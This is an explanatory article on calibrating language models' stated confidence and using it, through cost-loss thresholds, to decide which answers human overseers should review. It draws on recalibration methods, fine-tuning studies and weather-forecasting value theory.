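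The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate. Grading 100 random answers from the new set gives one to within about nine points either way if the true rate is 30%. That is crude but useful, since even an estimate of 39% would turn 0.9 into 0.79, which is much closer to 0.72 than the uncorrected number is.

Two methods estimate the new base rate without any grades. One uses the share of answers at each level. If a share $a'$ of Model B's answers is right, the share carrying 0.9 should be $0.75a' + 0.125(1-a')$. The observed share is 0.3125, and solving for $a'$ gives 0.30. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed the other method, which repeats a simple loop:

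1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct every confidence with the formula above, using the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected confidences as the new estimate, and go back to step 2 until it stops changing.

For Model B, the estimate falls from 60% to 49%, 41%, 37% and 34%, and settles at 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) notes that Saerens and colleagues found their loop better than the method based on shares. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that calibrating the classifier before running the loop beat methods that retrain the classifier. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the loop assumes the initial probabilities are reasonably accurate, an assumption that later work rarely mentions.

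Both methods also assume that the questions have become harder in exactly this way, which is the riskier assumption for an overseer. When applied to the set with more low-confidence answers, where a quarter of the answers have a stated confidence of 0.9, they estimate an accuracy of 20%, but the true accuracy is 45%. The correction then changes 0.9 to 0.60 and 0.3 to 0.07, although both numbers were already right. This raises the Brier score from 0.18 to 0.24.

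### A weaker link between confidence and correctness

In the last row of the first table, Model B still states 0.9 on half of its answers and gets 60% right overall. But its answers at 0.9 are now right only 65% of the time, and those at 0.3 are right 55% of the time. Its Brier score doubles to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.24 it would score by always stating the base rate.

Recalibration would replace 0.9 with 0.65 and 0.3 with 0.55. This removes the reliability term but leaves a Brier score of 0.2375, hardly better than that of the flat forecast. The prior-odds formula leaves the confidences unchanged because the base rate is the same as before. An overseer needs a different signal or has to review the answers without using the confidence.

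This could happen when the new questions lead the model to make more of the mistakes it makes confidently, such as repeating a popular misconception. It is the most dangerous of the three changes because the accuracy and the spread of stated confidence both look the same as before.

### Telling the changes apart

Without new grades, an overseer sees only how often the model states each number. If Model B starts to state 0.9 on a quarter of its answers, either of the first two changes could be the reason. A partial test is possible when a model uses more confidence levels. If the questions have only become harder, the new distribution of confidence must be a weighted average of the old distributions for right and wrong answers. If no weighted average fits, the overseer can rule out this explanation, but a fit proves little because the other changes can produce one too.

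Fifty graded answers at each level would usually settle the matter for Model B. The expected numbers of right answers are:

| | Right of 50 at 0.9 | Right of 50 at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| More low-confidence answers | 45 | 15 |
| Harder questions | 36 | 5 or 6 |
| Weaker link | 32 or 33 | 27 or 28 |

An overseer needs to grade the low-confidence answers to tell whether the questions are harder or the link between stated confidence and correctness is weaker. Grading only the confident answers would show that something was wrong but not which of the two it was, because chance alone moves those counts by about three. The difference matters because a simple correction is enough if the questions are harder, but there is no remedy for a weaker link.

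Medical statisticians face the same problem when a model built in a hospital is used in a general practice. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) relates the change in a model's performance to whether it predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. A model that predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol predicts an effect from its causes. If the new patients differ in age and cholesterol but the risk at each combination is the same, a calibrated model stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. A model that recognizes a current heart attack from chest pain predicts a cause from its effect. If the only difference in the new setting is that heart attacks are rarer, its AUROC stays the same but its calibration changes. When a third factor causes both the predictor and the outcome, as smoking causes both yellow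 fingers and lung cancer, both AUROC and calibration can change.

A language model's stated confidence probably tracks whether its answer is correct because both depend on whether the model knows the subject, not because either simply causes the other. So there is no general reason to expect reliability or AUROC to stay the same when the subject changes.

van Amsterdam's evidence from practice is thin on one side. A review of heart-disease models supplied 1,170 validation studies, and AUROC did vary more for models that predict the future, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. Another of van Amsterdam's points needs no data. If a model's calibration and AUROC both stay the same on a second test set, the likeliest reason is that the two sets hardly differ, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. A model that keeps one while the other moves has at least faced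 a real change.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but it may learn to do so only for the questions it trained on. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses a reward of correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared error of the stated confidence, so a right answer at 90% scores 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% scores −0.81. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from supplied paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create real uncertainty.

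*ConfTuner* needs no reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, its developers look at the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each number $i$ from 0 to 100. With $y$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they penalize

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2 .$$

If the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "50", and its answer is wrong, the penalty is $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.698$. The expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training used 2,000 graded answers and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

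*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence both before it reasons and after it answers. The reward trains the two numbers together, the first to match the share of sampled replies that get the question right and the second to match whether the answer given is correct.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains why reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to lower its confidence enough on harder questions. A model learns only from the numbers it writes, and the training signal for each number is proportional to the probability of writing it. Before training, three models that the paper examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, so they had little chance to learn when a low number is rewarded. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an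 easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on example replies before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 replies to each question and gives each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the replies are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The training examples cover all target values equally often. The model learns to state its confidence from every reply but learns the reasoning only from right ones.

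In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2026) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence on a mixture of hard exam questions, school mathematics and trivia. The target confidence for each answer was how often answers with the same level of agreement across samples had been right.

### Results on unfamiliar questions

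The table shows averages before and after each kind of training. "Familiar" questions are new questions from the datasets the model trained on, which for Qwen3-8B were eight sets of mathematics problems. "Unfamiliar" questions come from other datasets.

| | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
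| *ConfTuner*, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.66 → 0.69 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.71 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.59 → 0.06 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.60 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

In every row, some of the gain carries over to unfamiliar questions. The stated confidence of models trained this way is better calibrated than before and better separates right answers from wrong ones. *ConfTuner* improved both measures for all three of its models on all four unfamiliar datasets, though some gains were tiny. By contrast, training Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers alone raised its ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.40 to 0.46.

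But calibration on familiar questions is a poor guide to calibration elsewhere. The ECE of Damani and colleagues' model was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on the other datasets. They concede that calibration error on unfamiliar questions is often still high, and that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 elsewhere, so on average the shift made its confidence less reliable but barely affected its ability to rank answers. This looks more like the effect of harder questions, as in the Model B example, than a weaker link between confidence and correctness. Recalibrating on some graded answers from each new dataset could probably correct much of the error.

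A separate classifier generalized less well. Damani and colleagues trained one to judge the answers of a model trained only for correctness, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 on HotpotQA to 0.58 on other datasets. A probe on the same model's hidden states had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on other datasets, much worse than that of Xi and colleagues' probe on most new factual questions.

The results from *CALIBER* show how much depends on the new questions. It trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The skill scores are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores after training:

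| | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Skill, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Skill, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.24 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 | 0.23 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | −0.04 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 0.16 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.26 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | −2.4 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | −3.6 |

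On TriviaQA, the larger model's confidence is more useful than on the mathematics it was trained on, which is strong evidence of transfer. On GPQA, the smaller model's ECE fell by more than three quarters but its AUROC didn't change, so its stated confidence became lower without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where both models are right about 5% of the time, the trained confidence is far better than before training but still much worse than stating 5% for every answer.

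Results on familiar questions can also favour the wrong method. *CALIBER* reports a test in which the targets of the two numbers were swapped. The swap slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised its ECE on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529, and the model also did worse on the other two sets. Another method in the comparison, which asks for confidence only before the reasoning, gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics and 0.756 on SimpleQA. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.508, so its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. That is close to Model A's constant confidence, which is calibrated only where it happens to match the accuracy.

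The results for CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning are a similar reason for caution. It improved Qwen3-8B's ECE on unfamiliar datasets from 0.47 to 0.25 but worsened AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. When reinforcement learning followed, CalibSFT improved both measures for all five reward schemes tested.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the averages in the table conceal an outright failure:

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
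| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medical cases) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA while the ranking improved, and a further experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests why this can happen. They trained the model to state the raw agreement among its samples, without first converting it to observed accuracy. On familiar questions, AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but the average ECE was 0.32 instead of 0.06. So about half of the original improvement in ECE came from learning how accurate answers are at a given level of agreement, and that relation can easily differ in a new subject.

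Skill at one way of expressing confidence does not always carry over to another, either. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to get right. This did not improve the confidence the models stated in single answers, and training on single answers did not improve the comparisons. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together worked better than training it on single answers alone, and gave an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three unfamiliar datasets. *ConfTuner* reports a better result for a smaller change of format. Its models were trained to give percentages, but when they had to answer "high", "medium" or "low" instead, their confidence still ranked answers better than that of the untrained models.

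### Accuracy nearby, consistency elsewhere

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn from such training, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering each question, the model had to predict its accuracy, meaning the probability it gives to the correct option. A probe read the prediction from the model's last layer, and training adjusted both the probe and the model.

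They compared the predictions with the model's accuracy and its consistency. To calculate consistency, they applied the formula for semantic entropy to the probabilities of the options, divided the result by its maximum and subtracted that from 1. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if another one is, but its consistency is 0.88 either way. Like sampling agreement, consistency therefore can't detect mistakes that the model makes every time.

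Before training, the numbers the models stated had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, on topics that the training had left out. (Part of this jump may come from reading a probe instead of a written number.) But the predictions followed different things on different questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| | With accuracy | With consistency |
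|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Trained and tested on medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, but the medical test questions came from other specialties, such as ophthalmology. On medical questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, its predicted accuracy was often far too high and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

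To check whether distance from the training questions was responsible, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every dataset. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training set. The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

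Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any question, but can learn how often it is right only from questions like those someone has graded. A wrong answer may be as settled as a right one, and then the model has no internal sign of the error. This last point is speculation, and these were small models that answered without reasoning. A model that works through a problem might detect a mistake that it would otherwise make every time.

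If the finding holds more widely, trained confidence should still catch questions that the model answers inconsistently, even in a new subject, and this is useful because consistency correlates with accuracy. But when a new subject contains many errors that the model makes consistently, high-confidence answers are likely to be right less often than the record suggests. Recalibrating on newly graded answers can correct this if the errors are merely more common at every confidence level. It will not be enough if they are concentrated among the most confident answers, because confidence is then less closely linked to accuracy.

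### Recalibrating on agreement

Since grades for the new questions are the scarce item, it is tempting to do without them. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate on agreement instead of correctness:

1. Collect a few hundred ungraded questions and have the model answer each one twice.
2. Record 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.
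3. Take a confidence score for the first answer and fit a rising curve that predicts agreement from it, using the isotonic regression behind reliability diagrams.
4. In use, have the model answer once and read its confidence off the curve.

A single 1 or 0 is weak evidence about one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model would repeat its answer. The score can be the token-level confidence or a new score from a small classifier trained to predict agreement from the hidden states.

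With calibration and test questions from the same dataset, the learned score had an average ECE of 0.083 over 36 combinations of model and dataset. Token-level confidence had 0.197 and stated confidence 0.268. Zollo and colleagues then calibrated on some languages and tested on others, and did the same across two sets of mathematics problems and across three sets of factual questions. The ECEs were:

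| | Other languages | Other mathematics set | Other factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level confidence | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token-level, recalibrated on agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated on agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned score carries over fairly well to other languages and, from a poor starting point, to other factual questions. When it is learned on one mathematics set and applied to another, it barely improves on raw token-level confidence, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.127. Recalibrated token-level confidence does worse there than the raw version, so a correction learned on one set of problems can make confidence less accurate on another.

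An overseer may not need to transfer the curve, though. The method requires no grades, so anyone with a batch of the new questions can have the model answer each one twice and refit the curve. This removes the shift between the calibration questions and the ones in use, but it calibrates the confidence only to agreement. Zollo and colleagues prove that the remaining error can't exceed the curve's error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness. More questions reduce the curve's error, but measuring the gap requires graded answers. The gap is large when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample. The last row of the table gives a rough idea of its size, since agreement among 100 samples, used without a curve, was off by 0.14 on average on factual questions.

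## Deciding which answers to accept without review

Even if a model's answers at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, an overseer still has to decide whether that is reliable enough to skip review. It surely is for tagging holiday photos, because one wrong tag matters less than the time it would take to check ten, but it may not be for paying invoices. Meteorologists have a simple model for such decisions, which needs only the probability, the expense of a review and the loss from accepting a wrong answer.

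### The cost-loss model

A road authority can grit the roads tonight at a cost $C$. If it does not and ice forms, it loses $L$. If the chance of ice is $q$, doing nothing costs $qL$ on average, so gritting is cheaper when $q$ is greater than $C/L$. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this cost-loss model to the early twentieth century.

For a language model, a wrong answer takes the place of ice and a review takes the place of grit. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct, $C$ the cost of a review and $L$ the cost of an error that nobody catches. Assume for now that reviewers catch and correct every error. A review then costs $C$, and accepting the answer unread costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so accepting is cheaper when

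$$(1-p)L < C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a review costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $40, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review is 0.75. Machine-learning researchers call this use of a threshold the reject option, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The cost of a review is fairly easy to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculated it for content moderation by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. The cost of an error is harder to estimate, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. An overseer can therefore decide how many reviews they would pay for to prevent one error. If they would pay for 20, the threshold is 95%. Richardson cites studies that put $C/L$ at 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02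 to 0.05 for protecting orchards. The same ratios for reviews would give thresholds between 87.5% and 98%.

### What the three models' confidence is worth

Models A, B and C gave the same 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, with different confidence. With $C = 10$ and $L = 40$, the rule accepts every answer whose stated confidence is above 0.75:

| | Accepted | Errors among them | Reviewed | Total cost | Relative value |
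|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Accept everything | 100 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | −1 |
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 5 | 50 | 700 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 100 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | −1 |
| Model C, recalibrated | 50 | 5 | 50 | 700 | 0.5 |
| Perfect knowledge | 60 | 0 | 40 | 400 | 1 |

The last column is the relative economic value. It compares the cost $E$ of using the confidence with the cost of the best rule that ignores it, and divides the saving by the most that anyone could save:

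$$V = \frac{E_{\text{flat}} - E}{E_{\text{flat}} - E_{\text{perfect}}} .$$

Here $E_{\text{flat}}$ is 1,000, because reviewing everything is cheaper than accepting everything. Model B saves 300 of a possible 600, so its value is 0.5. The European weather centre ECMWF advises users to use the flat strategy when the value is below zero, so someone with only Model C's raw confidence should review everything.

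Model C costs 900 more than model B, entirely because of poor reliability. C's answers at 0.8 are right only 30% of the time, so accepting one costs 28 on average, while reviewing it would cost 10. The extra 18 on each of 50 answers accounts for the whole difference, and recalibration removes it. C also states 1.0 for answers that are right 90% of the time, but this adds no cost because both numbers are above the threshold of 0.75. Model A is perfectly reliable, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so the rule is safe to use with it. The rule saves nothing with A, however, because the amount of reviewing the overseer can avoid depends on resolution.

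In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in a model's stated probabilities, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. For example, if a model overstates every probability by ten points, an overseer who sets the threshold at 0.75 accepts answers with as little as a 65% chance of being right.

The value of a model's stated confidence depends on how much the overseer loses from an error. For Model B, the value is 0.625 if the loss is 25 instead of 40, and 0.17 if the loss is 80. If the loss is 200, the threshold is 0.95. Model B's stated confidence never gets that high, so it has no value and the overseer has to review everything.

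Model B's value peaks at 0.625, when $C/L$ equals the share of wrong answers, 0.4. Richardson shows that this maximum is always the share of bad events that prompt action minus the share of harmless cases that do. Model B sends 87.5% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones to review, a difference of 0.625. C. S. Peirce proposed this measure for Finley's tornado forecasts, which scored 0.523. Those much-criticized forecasts would have delivered more than half the saving of perfect ones for anyone whose precautions cost about 1.8% of the damage they prevented.

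All these values assume that the overseer knows how accurate each confidence level is. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, calls this the potential value and warns that the actual value may be lower if conditions change or if the sample used to set the threshold was too small. A small sample adds little to the average cost when a level's true accuracy is near the threshold. If answers at some level are right 70% of the time and the overseer has graded 20 of them, there is about a 24% chance that 16 or more are right and that the level wrongly appears to pass 0.75. Accepting such an answer costs 12 on average, compared with 10 for reviewing it. Only a large error in the estimated accuracy, such as Model C's, adds much to the cost.

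### Murphy curves

The Brier score contains neither $C$ nor $L$, so it can't show what confidence is worth at a particular threshold. A Murphy curve can. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, named it after Allan Murphy, who had shown in 1977 that the ranking of forecasts can depend on the choice of score. The curve plots the average avoidable loss against the threshold $\theta$. Each answer contributes

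- $2\theta$ if it is wrong and the rule accepts it
- $2(1-\theta)$ if it is right and the rule sends it to review
- 0 otherwise.

These amounts come from the cost-loss model, with $\theta = 1 - C/L$. Accepting a wrong answer loses $L$, but even someone who knew it was wrong would have spent $C$ to review it, so the avoidable loss is $L - C = \theta L$. Reviewing a right answer wastes $C = (1-\theta)L$. Dividing both amounts by $L/2$ gives the scores in the list.

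The area under the curve is the Brier score. To see why, take a wrong answer with confidence $v$. The rule accepts it at every threshold below $v$, and a right answer with the same confidence goes to review at every threshold above $v$. Adding up over all thresholds gives

$$\int_0^v 2\theta\,d\theta = v^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_v^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta = (1-v)^2,$$

which are the Brier penalties for a wrong and a right answer. The Brier score is thus an average over thresholds that gives all of them equal weight.

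The table shows the height of the curve at four thresholds; a lower curve is better. Model D is the calibrated model described earlier, which assigns a confidence of 1.0 to 36 answers, all correct, and 0.375 to the other 64, of which 24 are correct.

| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
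| Model C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Model D | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Model C has the worst Brier score, but at a threshold of 0.85 it is exactly as good as B, because the rule accepts the answers C gave with confidence 1.0 and sends those with confidence 0.8 to review. At a threshold of 0.75, C's avoidable loss is four times B's. Models B and D have the same Brier score, but B is better at a threshold of 0.5 and D is better at the three higher thresholds.

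The highest thresholds barely affect the Brier score. Thresholds above 0.9 contribute 0.006 to Model B's score and 0.0024 to Model D's. These contributions differ by less than 0.004, even though D is far more useful than B to an overseer who needs 95% certainty.

Curves from real forecasts can cross too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares solar flare forecasts from Trinity College Dublin and the Korean Space Weather Agency. The Dublin forecasts have the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean ones above 0.50. The Korean forecasts have a slightly better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but the Dublin forecasts are better for a user with a threshold of 0.2. If one set of forecasts has the lower curve at every threshold, it is better for every user and under every proper score.

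Richardson notes that the Brier skill score measures the overall value of forecasts to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that nearly all known examples are below 0.13. For forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which fell in about 2% of cases, the skill score was only 0.06, yet users with low ratios got up to about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts. A language model that is wrong 2% of the time could show the same pattern, so its stated confidence may be useful even if its skill score is near zero.

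### The right answers that a strict threshold rejects

When confidence scores have low resolution, a strict threshold has to reject many correct answers to keep out the wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimated how many by simulating a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

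If the 5% refers to the accepted answers, the overseer accepts about 380 of 1,000 answers, and 19 of those are wrong. The other 620 or so go to review, though 390 of them are correct. Rejecting so many correct answers is a serious drawback for a chatbot that has to answer or stay silent. It is a smaller problem for an overseer with reviewers, who can recover each correct answer with one review.

Yona and colleagues found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Some of the methods covered earlier do a little better on other tasks. The simulated percentages depend on more than AUROC. Model D's AUROC is 0.80, slightly below B's 0.8125, but an overseer can get under 5% errors from D by rejecting 40% of its right answers, while getting under 5% from B would mean rejecting everything. An overseer with a strict threshold should therefore measure directly whether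 the most confident answers contain almost no errors.

*READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for AI agents and gives mixed evidence on how much people still have to review. A rule that accepted cases above a confidence threshold sent the remaining 53.0%, on average, to people for review.

### Letting the model decide

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether ten models could decide when to answer if told the penalty for errors. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which rises from 9% to 99% as $\lambda$ goes from 0.1 to 100.

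The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right. But the models also kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that abstaining on most of them would have been better. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

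The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves. These are results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, as average points divided by $1+\lambda$:

| | Average confidence | Model decides | Threshold applied from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
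| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the threshold from outside raised all ten models' scores, but they all stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining. Like Model C, the models were too overconfident for the threshold to work, and the researchers had not recalibrated them. GPT-5-nano probably came closest to zero because its confidence seldom reached the threshold. Each penalty was tested on only 128 questions, but the gains were large.

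DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju obtained better decisions by also supplying the probability. They had eight models make predictions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and gave them a note with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The models then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. When no costs were stated, the models differed widely in when they deferred to a person. GPT-5-mini passed on half of its cases when the rule's accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%.

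The researchers next told two models that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for passing on a case, which again gives a threshold of 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases with neither stated penalties nor extra reasoning, 75.8% with the penalties, 73.2% with more reasoning and 87.1% with both. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the penalties alone barely helped, but combining them with more reasoning raised the figure from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen made the right choice in all but one borderline case. When the note about accuracy was missing, it made up a figure, and its share of right choices fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, so getting a trustworthy probability is still the harder problem.

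More capable models don't reliably make better decisions about when to answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline because they lack information or rest on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75.0% of the answerable questions right, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. However, it declined only 62.4% of the other questions, while GPT-5 declined 79.6%, and it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 when errors were weighted by their estimated severity. Switching on reasoning raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5% to 73.7% but lowered its weighted score from 0.748 to 0.691. Language models estimated the severity of most errors, so the weighted scores depend on how accurate those estimates are.

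Probabilities are also useful from a model that already decides well when to answer. If it only answers or abstains, it can't suit users with different costs, just as a forecast of only "rain" or "no rain" can't. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, measured the difference for an AI weather model. Ten days ahead, its single forecast had a maximum relative value of 0.07, and a version that gave probabilities had 0.32. An overseer should therefore ask the model for a number, recalibrate it, and let a simple program apply the threshold. The prompt then has to stay fixed, because Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent ways of asking can shift the confidence in the same answer enough to change the decision.

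### Unequal costs and too few reviewers

A single confidence threshold is rarely right for every answer, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a model moderates comments and a review costs $5. If leaving a real threat online costs $100 and removing a harmless joke costs $10, a verdict of "harmless" needs at least 95% confidence to skip review, while a verdict of "threat" needs only 50%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes this point for classifiers in general.

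The rule also assumes that a reviewer is always available. If there is time for only $k$ reviews, the same paper shows that the cheapest policy is to review the $k$ answers with the largest expected saving, $(1-p)L - C$, skipping any with a negative saving. These aren't always the least confident answers. With $C = 10$, reviewing an answer at 0.3 confidence saves 18 on average if an error costs 40, while reviewing one at 0.9 saves 30 if an error costs 400. Because the most valuable reviews are done first, each additional reviewer saves less than the one before.

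*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that an answer should have lower priority for review if a reviewer couldn't fix it. On the paper's test set, ranking answers by the value of a review caught about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but less harm remained afterward. That result depends on the paper's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

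Real reviewers miss errors and sometimes spoil right answers. Suppose they correct a share $h$ of the wrong answers and turn a share $s$ of the right ones into errors. A review then costs $C$ plus the errors that remain afterwards, and accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{h - C/L}{h + s}.$$

With perfect reviewers ($h = 1$, $s = 0$), this is the original rule. With $h = 0.8$, $s = 0.05$ and the usual costs, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.65, because less effective reviews are worthwhile for fewer answers.

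Imperfect reviewers also leave errors in the answers they check. If they catch 80% of errors and never make a correct answer wrong, Model B's 50 accepted answers contain five errors and its 50 reviewed answers still contain seven. A manager who considers only the accepted answers would therefore overlook most of the remaining errors.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) shows how poor reviewing can be. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, along with links and a search tool. Participants who saw no confidence information agreed with 52% of the wrong answers and 83% of the right ones, so $h = 0.48$ and $s = 0.17$. At those rates, having them review answers with more than a 74% chance of being right would add more errors than it removed, even if the reviews were free. The participants had no medical jobs,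 so professional reviewers should do much better, but the calculation shows why an overseer has to measure both rates.

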